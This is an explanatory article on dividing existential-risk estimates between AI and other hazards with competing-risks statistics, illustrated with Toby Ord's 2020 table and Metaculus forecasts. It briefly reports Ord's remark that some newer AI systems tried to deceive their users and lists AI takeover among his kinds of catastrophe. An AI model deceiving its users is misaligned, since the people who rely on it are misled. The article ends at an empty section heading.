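# Dividing existential risk estimates between AI and other hazards: competing-risks methods

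## What it means to divide an extinction estimate among causes

Researchers who study existential risk ask which events could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The usual candidates include nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some of these researchers, and many forecasters, publish probabilities. A total estimate is the probability of such an event from any cause by a stated date. A forecast may also include separate estimates for AI and for rival hazards, meaning all other causes. AI's share is the fraction of the total that a forecaster attributes to AI.

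Suppose a forecaster puts the total risk of extinction by 2100 at 10%, with 6 percentage points from AI, and later raises the total to 20%. The new figure for AI is 12% if AI keeps its three-fifths share, about 16% if the forecaster has changed their mind only about AI, and a little under 6% if the new information concerned only pandemics. The two totals alone don't determine the AI figure, and anyone using it to decide how much effort AI risk deserves would reach very different conclusions at 6% and at 16%.

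### Outcome, cause and date

Forecasters divide totals for several outcomes, and AI's share can differ among them. Extinction is the narrowest. ÓhÉigeartaigh's (2025) review of the field, *Extinction of the human species*, notes that existential risk also covers irrecoverable collapse short of extinction and some dystopian futures. The standard definition comes from Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks*, which counts any outcome that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. An existential catastrophe is an event of that kind. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, rejects the simpler view that only extinction counts, partly because humanity is bound to die out eventually anyway.

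A global catastrophe is less severe than extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one threshold of 10 million deaths and another of a tenth of the world's population. A common definition in forecasting requires the death of at least a tenth of humanity within about five years. Unlike extinction, such a disaster can happen more than once.

The share of risk assigned to each cause depends on the outcome being estimated. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites modelling in which a war between Russia and the United States kills over 5 billion people, but judges nuclear war unlikely to cause extinction directly. Nuclear war should therefore account for a larger share of the risk of global catastrophe than of the risk of extinction, which leaves a smaller share of the catastrophe risk for AI. A forecaster also can't get from one outcome to the other just by multiplying the probability of an AI catastrophe by the probability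 that it proves final. That calculation includes only existential outcomes that come with the specified AI catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also counts those that come without one, such as a gradual and permanent loss of human control.

An estimate also needs to state the cause. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and existential risk, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. Half of the answers were between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

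The question named no cause. The same questionnaire also asked when artificial general intelligence would arrive and whether the problem of misaligned AI should receive more resources, so a reader can easily mistake the 25% for the risk from AI and so assume that AI's share is 100%. Some respondents' comments do not fit that reading. One thought full extinction fairly hard to bring about and expected most of the probability to come from later effects of technological progress, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Most of the group already consider these risks serious, which probably pushes the total up.

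Other surveys specify AI as the cause. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked an audience at Harvard about AI-caused extinction or severe disempowerment resulting from unimpeded AI development. The outcome is close to the one in the February survey, but the question makes the cause explicit and adds a condition, unimpeded development, that the February question lacked. The two results are therefore not estimates of the same quantity.

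### Hazard, survival and cumulative incidence

The mathematics for dividing a total risk among causes comes mainly from medical statistics. A patient with cancer may die of the cancer or of heart disease, and dying of one rules out dying of the other. Statisticians call such causes competing risks. Extinction risks compete in the same way, because AI cannot cause human extinction if a pandemic has already done so.

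The basic quantity is the cause-specific hazard, h_k(t), which is the rate at which cause k causes extinction at time t, among possible futures in which humanity has survived every cause until then. *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, a paper by Anders Sandberg, shows that if disasters of some type arrive at a rate λ, and each has probability p of killing everyone, the hazard is p times λ. For example, a war that occurs once in 200 years on average and has a 2% chance of causing extinction contributes a hazard of 0.01% a year.

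Adding up one cause's hazard from now until time t gives its cumulative hazard, H_k(t). The probability of surviving all K causes until then is

S(t) = exp(−[H₁(t) + H₂(t) + … + H_K(t)])

and the total estimate is 1 − S(t). The part that belongs to cause k is its cumulative incidence, the probability that cause k strikes first, by time t, with all the other causes operating:

F_k(t) = ∫₀ᵗ h_k(s) S(s) ds

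*On the relation between the cause‐specific hazard and the subdistribution rate* (Putter, Schumacher and van Houwelingen, 2020) gives both formulas for the case of two causes. In the second formula, S(s) is the probability that the world lasts until moment s, and h_k(s) is the rate at which cause k then strikes. Integrating their product over all moments until t gives the probability that cause k ends the world by t.

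If the hazards stay constant and add up to h, the integral has a simple solution:

F_k(t) = (h_k / h) × (1 − exp(−ht))

The right-hand bracket is the total estimate, and h_k / h is the share of cause k. The shares add up to one, so the cumulative incidences add up to the total. The incidences also add up to the total when the hazards change over time, because the total grows at the rate h(s)S(s) at each time s, and each unit of that growth belongs to exactly one cause.

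Under a constant hazard, the probability of extinction also depends heavily on the end date. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes the head of alignment science at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10% "within the next decade". Shendruk then restates this as a chance of destruction by 2030, which was then about four years away. If the hazard is constant, a 10% chance over ten years is only about a 4% chance over four years.

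An example from ordinary mortality shows how much the cumulative incidence of one cause depends on the others. *Monitoring Temporal Trends in Cancer Survival* describes two patients, one aged 50 and the other 80, whose cancers kill at the same rate. The older patient is less likely to die of cancer because they are more likely to die of something else first. As an illustration, let cancer kill at 2% a year in both cases, and let all other causes kill at 0.5% a year at age 50 and 8% a year at age 80. Over ten years, the younger patient has a 17.7% chance of dying of cancer and the older one a 12.6% chance.

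The same thing can happen to a single patient. *A reproducible and extensible framework for benchmarking competing risks survival models* (Sierra, McLean and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical cancer therapy that raises the risk of cardiovascular death and leaves the cancer hazard unchanged. Fewer patients then die of cancer because more die of cardiovascular disease first.

This is why the forecaster with the 10% total ends up slightly below 6% for AI if only the pandemic hazard has gone up. A total of 10% corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.105, of which AI contributes 0.063. A total of 20% corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.223. AI still contributes 0.063, which is now 28% of the hazard, so it accounts for about 5.7 percentage points of the 20% total. The AI estimate falls because a pandemic comes first in a few more scenarios, even though AI has become no safer.

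### Net probability

A forecaster might instead mean the net probability, which is how likely AI would be to end humanity by 2100 if nothing else could. *Marginal measures and causal effects using the relative survival framework* describes the counterpart in cancer research, net survival, as survival in a hypothetical world where cancer is the only possible cause of death. Cancer researchers call the probability with every cause operating "crude", and *Cancer outcomes research* confirms that the crude probability of death is the same as the cumulative incidence.

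If the causes are independent, the net probability of cause k is 1 − exp(−H_k(t)). Take a hazard of 0.3% a year for AI and 0.1% a year for all rival hazards together, over the 74 years from 2026 to 2100:

| | Hazard per year | Cumulative incidence | Net probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.3% | 19.2% | 19.9% |
| Rival hazards | 0.1% | 6.4% | 7.1% |
| Sum | 0.4% | 25.6% | 27.0% |

The total estimate is 25.6%, close to the median in the February survey. The cumulative incidences add up to this total, but the net probabilities add up to 1.4 points more. The excess is the probability that AI and another hazard would each have ended humanity before 2100 if the other had not existed, which is counted twice when the net probabilities are added.

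The difference hardly matters when the totals are small. For net probabilities of 3% and 1%, the overlap is 0.03 percentage points, far less than anyone's uncertainty about either figure. Adding large net probabilities can give an impossible total. For example, 60% and 50% add up to 110%, while the chance that at least one of two independent causes occurs is 80%. If both hazards are constant, the first cause accounts for about 46 percentage points of that 80% and the second for about 34.

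### The censoring error

Medical researchers often produce net probabilities by accident. Some patients leave a study before it ends, so their later fate is unknown. Statisticians call this censoring, and standard methods handle it by assuming that the missing patients still face the same risk as those who stayed. That is reasonable for a patient who moved to another city, but not for one in a cancer study who died of a heart attack and can no longer die of cancer. A researcher who treats the heart attack as censoring in effect assumes that the dead patient could still die of cancer, and so overstates the probability of dying of it.

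Jeanselme, Tom and Barrett (2025), in *Competing Risks*, prove that the overstatement, as a fraction of the inflated figure, equals the probability that a rival would have come first, given that the cause in question would have struck by the stated date. In the table above, this is about 3.5% of AI's net probability and 10% of the net probability for rival hazards. The fraction is larger for the smaller hazard because it faces the larger competitor. Calculating AI's share from the net column therefore gives slightly less than the correct 75%.

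Ignoring death from other causes can greatly inflate estimates of risk in old age. *Global, regional, and country-specific lifetime risks of osteoarthritis, 1990–2021* cites an estimate that a 70-year-old's lifetime risk of Alzheimer's disease is 43% if one ignores those deaths and 7% if one accounts for them. The mistake is also common. Jeanselme and colleagues cite a review of 100 publications in which nearly half used the standard method despite competing risks, and a third of those overestimated the risk by more than 10%.

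The wording of a question can introduce the same error into extinction forecasts. A careful respondent who is asked how likely AI is to cause extinction by 2100, assuming that nothing else does so first, gives something close to a net probability. Adding that answer to similar ones for pandemics and nuclear war overstates the total risk of extinction.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), for example, adjusts forecasts of pandemic risk for the chance that either non-biological extinction or transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake society, arrives first. It treats these two events as mutually exclusive and adds their probabilities. For superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests, the sum is 0.9% plus 2.75%, or 3.65%. For domain experts it is 5.1% plus 25%, or 30.1%. The adjustment is therefore almost negligible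 for the superforecasters but large for the experts. The author concedes that the superforecasters probably do not believe the two events are mutually exclusive.

Net probabilities are still useful for asking how large one risk would be if the others disappeared, but nobody observes a world without the others. *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* explains that when a patient dies of one cause, we cannot observe when another would have killed them. We therefore cannot estimate net probabilities from the data without assuming that the causes are independent, and we cannot use the data to test that assumption.

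### One humanity and no observed extinction

Even a cumulative incidence, which needs no such assumption, is normally estimated from many observed deaths. One of the datasets that Sierra and colleagues use contains 50,000 breast cancer patients. For human extinction, the only case is humanity, which has not gone extinct. After applying survival curves to humanity, Sandberg concluded that we do not know enough "to make a sensible mortality table".

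The long survival of humans and their ancestors is evidence that the extinction hazard from nature is low. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports an estimate, based on the track record of the genus *Homo*, that the probability of extinction from causes unrelated to human activity is below one in 870,000 a year. Over 74 years that is less than 0.01%. The record holds no comparable evidence about advanced AI or engineered pathogens, which did not exist for most of it. Shendruk complains that figures for AI extinction have no data behind them, which is right if data means observed frequencies.

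The formulas organise judgements and can show when they are inconsistent, but they do not supply the missing data. Suppose a forecaster publishes a total extinction risk of 25%, with 20% for AI and 10% for rival hazards. These cannot all be cumulative incidences, because the parts add up to 30%. They could be net probabilities, but then AI and a rival would both have struck in 5% of worlds, compared with 2% if the hazards were independent. The forecaster has either made a mistake or believes the hazards are dependent, for example because they share a cause. It would help to find out which before revising the total.

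A forecaster can revise the estimates in three ways. Proportional rescaling multiplies every cause's probability by the same factor, so AI keeps its share of the new total. With cause-specific hazards, the forecaster changes the rate of each cause that the new evidence concerns, then recalculates every cause's cumulative incidence. With a subdistribution hazard, the forecaster revises AI's probability directly. This hazard is a rate that determines AI's cumulative incidence by itself, and its denominator still includes worlds that another cause has already ended.

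## Toby Ord's 2020 table: fitting component risks to a total

In 2020 Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, published *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk. One of its tables lists his estimates of the probability that each of eleven causes leads to an existential catastrophe within the next 100 years, followed by a total.

| Cause | Ord's estimate | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
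| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
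| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% |
| Total | 1 in 6 | 16.7% |

"Unaligned" AI means AI whose goals conflict with humanity's. The row for other human-made risks includes dystopian regimes and nanotechnology, and the row for unforeseen risks covers dangers nobody has identified yet.

### What the estimates mean

The figures are Ord's personal judgements. Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, asked him how seriously people should take the 1 in 6. Ord replied that the evidence in the book does not compel a reader to accept any of the numbers. He said he included them because a phrase like "serious risk" could describe a one-in-a-million chance or a far larger one.

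Ord also warns against reading the estimates as precise. In a passage that Aird (2020) quotes in a database of existential risk estimates, Ord says they are meant "to show the right order of magnitude" and that each could easily be three times higher or lower. For AI, the range is about 3% to 30%. If the combined risk from all other causes stays at 6.7 percentage points, which is what remains of Ord's total after subtracting AI, then AI's share of the total risk is a third at the bottom of that range and about four fifths at the top.

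Some critics disagree with Ord by much more than a factor of three. Aird lists a reply by James Fodor, who put the risk from unaligned AI at 0.05% over the same period. Fodor considered only one route to catastrophe and asked readers not to take the number very seriously. If 0.05% replaced Ord's 10%, the rows of his table would add up to about 9%, and AI would account for about half a percent of that total.

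Ord's estimates assume that humanity makes a serious effort to reduce the risks. He told Wiblin and colleagues that the total would be about 1 in 3 if people mostly kept ignoring them. He expects near misses and visible progress in the technology to prompt action, especially on AI and engineered pandemics. He did not divide the 1 in 3 among causes, but if the response reduces those two hazards by the same factor and leaves the others unchanged, AI's share of the 1 in 3 must be higher than its share of the 1 in 6. Ord's 10% for AI is also not comparable with answers to questions that rule out such a response, like the one Kestin and Soares asked about unimpeded AI development.

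Ord dates a catastrophe from the moment humanity loses its potential, which can come well before most of the deaths. If warming passed a point of no return in 2060 and an AI system killed the survivors in 2090, Ord's rule would date the catastrophe to 2060 and attribute it to climate change. Competing-risks methods need a rule like this to determine which cause came first.

A row can also include catastrophes that started with something else. Wiblin and colleagues report Ord's estimate that great-power war effectively contributes more than a percentage point of existential risk over the next century. The nuclear war row is only 0.1%, so most of that contribution must be in other rows. For example, a war that led a government to release an engineered pathogen would add to the row for engineered pandemics.

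Ord got his 10% figure for AI by multiplying two estimates, about a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity within the century and a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future.

### Why the rows add up to more than the total

The eleven rows add up to 19.0%, or about 1 in 5.3, which is 2.3 percentage points more than the stated total. The difference is easy to miss. Wiblin and colleagues, for example, read most of the rows aloud, summarise the remaining risks as "about 1 in 30 or 1 in 20", and conclude that everything adds up to 1 in 6. The sum is 16.9% if the remaining risks are 1 in 30, but the rows for unforeseen and other human-made risks total 5.3%, or about 1 in 19.

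Adding the rows is correct if they are cumulative incidences, but double-counts some worlds if they are net probabilities. For net probabilities of independent causes, the chance of surviving all of them is the product of the separate survival probabilities:

0.9 × 0.967 × 0.967 × 0.98 × 0.997 ≈ 0.822

The first four factors are for AI, engineered pandemics, unforeseen risks and other human-made risks, and the last combines the seven smallest rows. The total is then 17.8%, or 1 in 5.6.

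Rounding alone can reconcile the 17.8% figure with Ord's total of 1 in 6, because any total between 15.4% and 18.2% is 1 in 6 to the nearest whole denominator. The plain sum of 19.0% would round to 1 in 5, but Ord also rounded the individual risks. If the AI estimate had been 1 in 11 before rounding, the sum would have been 18.1%, which rounds to 1 in 6.

Dependence could explain the gap only if the rows are net probabilities, because cumulative incidences add up to the total however the hazards are linked. If they are net probabilities, independence accounts for 1.1 points of the 2.3-point gap. To explain all of it, the double counting would have to be about twice as large as under independence. For example, AI and an engineered pandemic would have to threaten the same possible futures more often than they would by chance, perhaps because poor international cooperation makes both more likely.

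Ord's view of great-power war suggests that he believes some hazards are linked. But he describes the estimates as best guesses about what will actually happen, with every danger present, which fits cumulative incidence better. Rounding is also the simpler explanation for the two-point gap, and the gap is tiny beside the threefold uncertainty in the largest row, so it doesn't support any inference about dependence. In an appendix, Ord discusses how risks combine, mainly to show the value of reducing one of them.

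Component estimates can also add up to less than the total. In a 2008 conference survey that Aird includes, the median estimates for AI, nanotechnology, pandemics and nuclear weapons sum to 13.6%, while the median estimate for extinction from any cause, which was asked for separately, was 19%.

Anyone who wants to calculate AI's share from Ord's table has to close the gap somehow, and the choice affects the answer:

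| Method | AI | All other causes | Total | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every row and replace the total | 10.0% | 9.0% | 19.0% | 53% |
| Treat the rows as net probabilities of independent causes with constant hazards | 9.6% | 8.3% | 17.8% | 54% |
| Keep the total and shrink every row by the same factor | 8.8% | 7.9% | 16.7% | 53% |
| Keep the total and the AI row, and shrink the other rows | 10.0% | 6.7% | 16.7% | 60% |

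The parts of the 17.8% total appear to add up to 17.9% only because of rounding. Most readers would calculate AI's share by dividing Ord's 10% by the stated total of 1 in 6. This in effect keeps AI at 10% and shrinks only the other rows to fit the total, so AI's share comes out about seven points higher than when it is calculated from the rows alone.

### What Ord has said since 2020

Ord, in *The Precipice Revisited*, a lecture from February 2024, went through four of the risks and described how each had changed.

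Climate risk had gone down for two reasons. Emissions were heading for the lower middle of the range that scientists had considered, well below the worst case behind many of the direst predictions. Scientists had also narrowed their estimate of how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles, from a likely range of 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which makes extreme warming less probable. Ord points out that cutting emissions made the world safer, whereas the research on warming showed that it had already been safer than people feared. A forecaster should lower the estimated climate hazard in both cases.

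Nuclear risk had gone up. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought nuclear powers closer to war, and the last arms control treaty between Russia and the United States was due to expire in February 2026, so Ord thought stockpiles would probably grow. The MacArthur Foundation had also stopped funding work on reducing nuclear risk, after supplying about 45% of the money for it.

Ord saw no clear trend in pandemic risk. Covid-19 had exposed weak institutions, and governments had spent little on preparing for the next pandemic. But several vaccines were ready within a year, compared with a previous record of ten years, and better air filtration and genetic sequencing could help protect against unfamiliar pathogens. Ord also worried that AI would help more people make biological weapons.

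Developments in AI were also mixed. When Ord wrote the book, the leading systems learned by playing games and pursued victory relentlessly. The language models that had since replaced them did not inherently pursue goals and had learned a great deal about human values from text, although getting them to act on those values remained a problem. However, some of the world's largest companies had joined the race to build advanced AI. Governments had started to take the risk seriously, which Ord counted as an improvement.

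Ord gave no new probabilities. He said that the originals were rounded, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and that "none of them have moved that far". Listeners have to infer any revised total, and the two risks with a clear direction hardly affect it. If nuclear risk had tripled and climate risk had vanished, the total would be only 0.1 percentage points higher and AI's share would still be about 60%. Both figures depend almost entirely on the risks from AI and pandemics, for which he gave no direction.

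80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, asked Ord in 2025 whether his 1 in 10 estimate for AI had risen or fallen. "I'm not sure," he said, and again weighed the fortunate features of language models against the race between companies. Some of those features were already weakening. In *Will AI Destroy Humanity?*, a podcast interview from November 2025, Ord explained that newer training methods had made the systems behave more like goal-seeking agents again, and that some had tried to deceive their users. He considered AI the greatest risk at present, especially for this decade, but did not estimate its probability.

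In the same interview, Ord described four kinds of AI catastrophe: a takeover by AI, a takeover by people using AI, weapons developed with AI's advice, and a gradual loss of human power. The only AI row in the 2020 table is for unaligned AI. A pandemic that someone engineered with AI's help could belong in that row or in the one for engineered pandemics. If he published a higher figure for AI now, some of the increase might come from defining the category more broadly.

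Ord's latest comments bear on one of the two judgements behind the 10%. Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, reports that Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from about three years to more than 100 years away. Ord defines transformative AI as a system that could take over the world and would at least double the pace of scientific progress. If the interval leaves 10% at each end, his probability that such a system arrives within a century is between 50% and 90%.

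At 80%, for example, an unchanged 20% chance of losing control would give a risk of 16%. The risk would stay at 10% only if the chance of losing control had fallen to 12.5%. This calculation is not an updated estimate from Ord, who defined the technology differently in 2020 and may also have changed his mind about the chance of losing control. He does not seem to have published newer figures, so the 2020 table is still the one to use.

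### The running example

If Ord's 10% for AI is treated as a cumulative incidence within a total of 16.7%, AI's share of the total is 60%, and the other hazards account for the remaining 6.7 percentage points. Ord's own rows give those hazards 9.0%, but this method keeps the two figures that people usually quote.

Assume also that every hazard is constant over the 100 years. The probability of survival is 5/6, so the total cumulative hazard is −ln(5/6) = 0.182. With constant hazards, AI's share of this is the same as its share of the total probability:

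| | Cumulative incidence | Share of total | Cumulative hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10.0% | 60% | 0.109 |
| Rival hazards | 6.7% | 40% | 0.073 |
| Total | 16.7% | 100% | 0.182 |

AI's hazard is therefore about 0.11% a year, and the other risks' combined hazard is about 0.07%. Ord does not believe the hazards are constant. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he did not really think AI or engineered pandemics could cause an existential catastrophe in the following year, though they well might within the century. The division in the table would stay the same if the hazards grew over time, provided AI's hazard remained one and a half times as large as that of the other risks. It would change if one came much earlier than the other.

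Suppose the forecaster raises the total to 25% for the same 100 years. Ord has not made this revision. The probability of survival falls from 83.3% to 75%, and the total cumulative hazard rises from 0.182 to 0.288. The forecaster still has to decide how much of the 25% to attribute to AI.

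## Metaculus: AI's share as a conditional probability

One way to decide is to estimate AI's share separately from the total. Tamay Besiroglu (2018), in the *Ragnarök Question Series*, wrote questions of this kind for Metaculus, an online platform where volunteers publish probabilities for future events and the site combines them. Metaculus lists 14 questions in the series, and three of them determine the figure for AI:

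- the total estimate, T, which is the probability of a global catastrophe by 2100, meaning that the human population falls by at least 10% within five years or less;
- AI's share, s, which is the probability that AI is the cause if such a catastrophe occurs;
- the severity, q, which is the probability that an AI catastrophe cuts the population by 95% or more, a near-extinction.

The probability of a global catastrophe caused by AI is T × s, where T is the total probability of a global catastrophe and s is AI's share of it. The probability of a near-extinction caused by AI is T × s × q, where q is the probability that a catastrophe caused by AI becomes a near-extinction. *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a forum post about these and similar forecasts, multiplies a total of 33% by a share of 40% to get a 13.2% probability of a catastrophe caused by AI. It also quotes the criterion for blaming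 AI, which is that the catastrophe results "principally from the deployment of some artificial intelligence system(s)". People could disagree about whether a pandemic that someone designed with AI's help meets the "principally" requirement.

The current figures are lower. The forecast on Besiroglu's question *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* was 35% in October 2025. Metaculus forecasters put AI's share at 25% in June 2026, and the chance that an AI catastrophe would be a near-extinction at 30% in November 2025. Multiplying the first two figures gives 8.75% for an AI catastrophe, and multiplying all three gives 2.6% for a near-extinction caused by AI. If forecasters raised the first figure to 45% and kept the other two, the results would rise to 11.3% and 3.4% without anyone having changed their mind about AI.

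The series has similar questions for the other causes. The table applies the 35% total to values from between July 2025 and September 2026:

| Cause | Share of catastrophes | Catastrophe by 2100 | Near-extinction, given a catastrophe | Near-extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 25% | 8.75% | 30% | 2.63% |
| Biotechnology | 23% | 8.05% | 7% | 0.56% |
| Nuclear war | 22% | 7.70% | 5% | 0.39% |
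| Other risks | 20.6% | 7.21% | 23.9% | 1.72% |
| Climate change or geoengineering | 10% | 3.50% | 1% | 0.04% |
| Natural pandemics | 9% | 3.15% | no question | – |
| Nanotechnology | 2.5% | 0.88% | 49% | 0.43% |
| Sum | 112% | 39.2% | | 5.8% |

AI accounts for 22% of the summed catastrophe risk but 46% of the summed near-extinction risk. Forecasters expect nuclear wars and engineered pandemics to leave most people alive, and think an AI catastrophe is much more likely to cause near-extinction. The shares add up to more than 100%, for reasons explained below.

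### Proportional rescaling

If the total changes and the shares do not, every cause's probability changes by the same factor. With F_k for the cumulative incidence of cause k, T for the old total and T′ for the new one, proportional rescaling is

F′_k = F_k × (T′ / T)

The running example starts from Ord's estimate of 10% for AI within a total of 1 in 6. Raising the total to 25% multiplies it by 1.5, so AI goes from 10% to 15% and the other hazards go from 6.7% to 10%. AI's share is still 60%.

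The underlying hazards have to increase by slightly more, a factor of 1.58, because at higher hazards fewer worlds survive to be at risk in the later years. If the hazards are constant, multiplying each by 1.58 gives the same 15% and 10%.

The formula works for cumulative incidences but not for net probabilities. For example, two independent causes with net probabilities of 60% and 50% combine to a total of 80%. If a forecaster multiplies both by 95/80 to reach a total of 95%, they become 71% and 59%, which combine to only 88%.

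### When the shares should stay the same

The justification for rescaling comes from a rule that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed for revising beliefs. Ordinary conditionalisation tells people what to believe once they have learned something for certain. Jeffrey's rule covers the case where experience makes a proposition more or less probable without settling it. Let C be the proposition that a catastrophe occurs by the stated date, and A the proposition that AI causes one. If the probability of C changes from P(C) to P′(C), the rule gives

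P′(A) = P(A | C) × P′(C) + P(A | not C) × P′(not C)

The second term is zero because AI cannot cause a catastrophe that does not occur. The first term is AI's old share multiplied by the new total, so this update is proportional rescaling.

The rule is valid only if the new evidence leaves P(A | C) unchanged, a condition that philosophers call rigidity. In the running example, the odds of catastrophe rise from 1:5 to 1:3, so by Bayes' theorem the evidence must be 5/3 times as probable if a catastrophe occurs as if none does. For rigidity to hold, the evidence must also be equally probable whether AI or another hazard causes the catastrophe. If it were instead twice as probable given a catastrophe caused by AI as given one caused by another hazard, and the total still rose to 25%, the figure for AI would be 18.75%, not 15%.

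The Doomsday argument and the Fermi paradox, which Besiroglu mentions among the ways of estimating the total, come close to meeting the condition. According to the Doomsday argument, humanity probably will not last long enough for the number of people born so far to become a tiny fraction of all the people who ever live. Anyone convinced by this should expect an earlier end but learns nothing about its cause. The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why we see no other civilisations, and one possible answer is that they tend to destroy themselves.

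Even the Fermi paradox may be stronger evidence for some causes of extinction than for others. An AI that destroyed its makers might go on to spread through space, where we could expect to notice it. Seeing no sign of other civilisations would then be better evidence for engineered pandemics and nuclear war than for AI. More practical evidence can also affect causes unequally, even when it seems to be about humanity's general resilience. For example, a discovery that the world's food reserves are smaller than people thought matters more for a nuclear winter than for an AI takeover.

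Rescaling is therefore reasonable when a forecaster has reason to revise the total risk but does not know which hazards account for the change. It is the wrong method when the evidence, such as a new nuclear weapons treaty, concerns only one hazard.

### Vertical modelling

Medical statisticians also split a total risk in this way. *Dynamic Aspects of Competing Risks with Application to Medical Data* (Nicolaie, 2014) sets out a method called vertical modelling, which Nicolaie, van Houwelingen and Putter had published in 2010. The statistician first estimates when patients die, whatever the cause, and then the probability of each cause given the time of death.

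That second quantity is the relative hazard, the hazard of cause k divided by the hazard of all causes together:

π_k(t) = h_k(t) / h(t)

If f(t) is the probability density of the date of death from any cause, the cumulative incidence of cause k is

F_k(t) = ∫₀ᵗ π_k(s) f(s) ds

The relative hazard is the fraction of deaths at each moment that are due to cause k, and the integral adds up those deaths over time. The result equals the cumulative incidence calculated from the cause-specific hazards, because π_k(s) × f(s) equals h_k(s) × S(s).

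An older approach works in the opposite order, first estimating the probability that a patient will eventually die of each cause and then estimating when. Nicolaie objects that this treats the cause of death as settled from the outset. Applied to humanity, it would divide possible worlds into those already fated to end through AI and those already fated to end in some other way.

Vertical modelling also suits deaths with no recorded cause. The timing of these deaths is still informative, so the statistician uses them to estimate the total hazard but not the relative hazards. Similarly, when evidence suggests a higher extinction risk without indicating a cause, a forecaster can raise the total and leave the shares unchanged.

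Nicolaie applied the method to 8,966 leukaemia patients and obtained more precise cumulative incidences than the standard method, because the model smooths the relative hazards over time. Extinction forecasters have no data on deaths to fit such a model to, so they can borrow its decomposition but not its estimation procedure.

AI's share of the catastrophes before 2100 is an average of its relative hazard, weighted by when the catastrophes happen, so a single share for the whole century hides any variation in the relative hazard over time. If the relative hazard does vary, new evidence about when catastrophes will happen changes AI's share, even when the estimate of the relative hazard at each date stays the same.

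Suppose that in the running example AI causes 80% of the catastrophes in the first 50 years and 40% of those in the next 50, and that half of the 16.7% total falls in each period. AI then accounts for 6.7 points in the first period and 3.3 in the second, or 10% altogether. If the total rises to 25%, AI's figure becomes 16.7% if the extra 8.3 points all fall in the first period, or 13.3% if they all fall in the second. Rescaling gives 15%, which is right only if the extra risk is split evenly between the two periods.

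Metaculus forecasters expect AI catastrophes to come early. According to *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, their median date for one, if it happens this century, had stayed between 2035 and 2037 for more than a year. Unless they expect the other hazards to peak equally soon, AI's relative hazard must be higher in the coming decades than near 2100. A forecaster who raises the total because of dangers in the 2080s should then raise AI's figure less than proportionally.

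### What happened when forecasters revised their totals

Besiroglu's summaries of the series from June 2022 and September 2023 make it possible to test whether the shares stay fixed in practice. They give more weight to forecasters with better track records, so the figures are not comparable with the medians in the first table. For the three largest named hazards, the middle column shows what rescaling the June figures to the new sum would have predicted:

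| Cause | June 2022 | Rescaled to the new sum | September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3.06% | 4.52% | 6.16% |
| Biotechnology | 2.21% | 3.26% | 1.52% |
| Nuclear war | 1.87% | 2.76% | 2.86% |
| Sum | 7.14% | 10.54% | 10.54% |

The prediction for nuclear war is nearly right. For AI it captures less than half of the increase, and for biotechnology it predicts a rise when the risk fell. Giving the whole increase to AI and leaving the other two unchanged would have been more accurate, with errors for the three causes adding up to 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for rescaling. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, so forecasters had plenty of news about AI in particular.

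This test uses the sum of three causes in place of the actual total, but the total can also be calculated. The June total was almost certainly 17%, because the three figures are exactly 17% multiplied by 18%, 13% and 11%, and no other whole-number percentage above 1% divides all three into whole-number shares. The September figures fit a total of 22%, with shares of 28% for AI, 6.9% for biotechnology and 13% for nuclear war. If so, rescaling alone would have raised the AI figure only to 4.0%. The rest of the increase came from AI's share, which rose from 18% to 28% although the method required it to stay the same.

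An undated and apparently earlier version of the summary, *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, gives 3.99% for AI and 4.18% for each of biotechnology and nuclear war. By June 2022, the AI estimate had fallen by 23% of its earlier value, the biotechnology estimate by 47% and the nuclear war estimate by 55%.

Rescaling does worse on the most recent revision. In autumn 2024, Metaculus showed a 30% total probability of catastrophe and a median AI share of 35%, so the probability of an AI catastrophe was 10.5%. The total has since risen to 35%. Rescaling would have raised AI's figure to 12.3%, but it fell to 8.75% because AI's share dropped to 25%. The probability that an AI catastrophe would lead to near-extinction fell even more, from 65% to 30%. Together, these declines lowered the implied probability of an AI near-extinction from 6.8% to 2.6%.

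In all of these cases, forecasters changed the shares along with the total. This is consistent with Jeffrey's rule, which applies only if the shares stay fixed. But it suggests that they seldom do, and that someone who sees a new total on Metaculus should look up the new share instead of assuming the old one.

### Different forecasters and weak incentives

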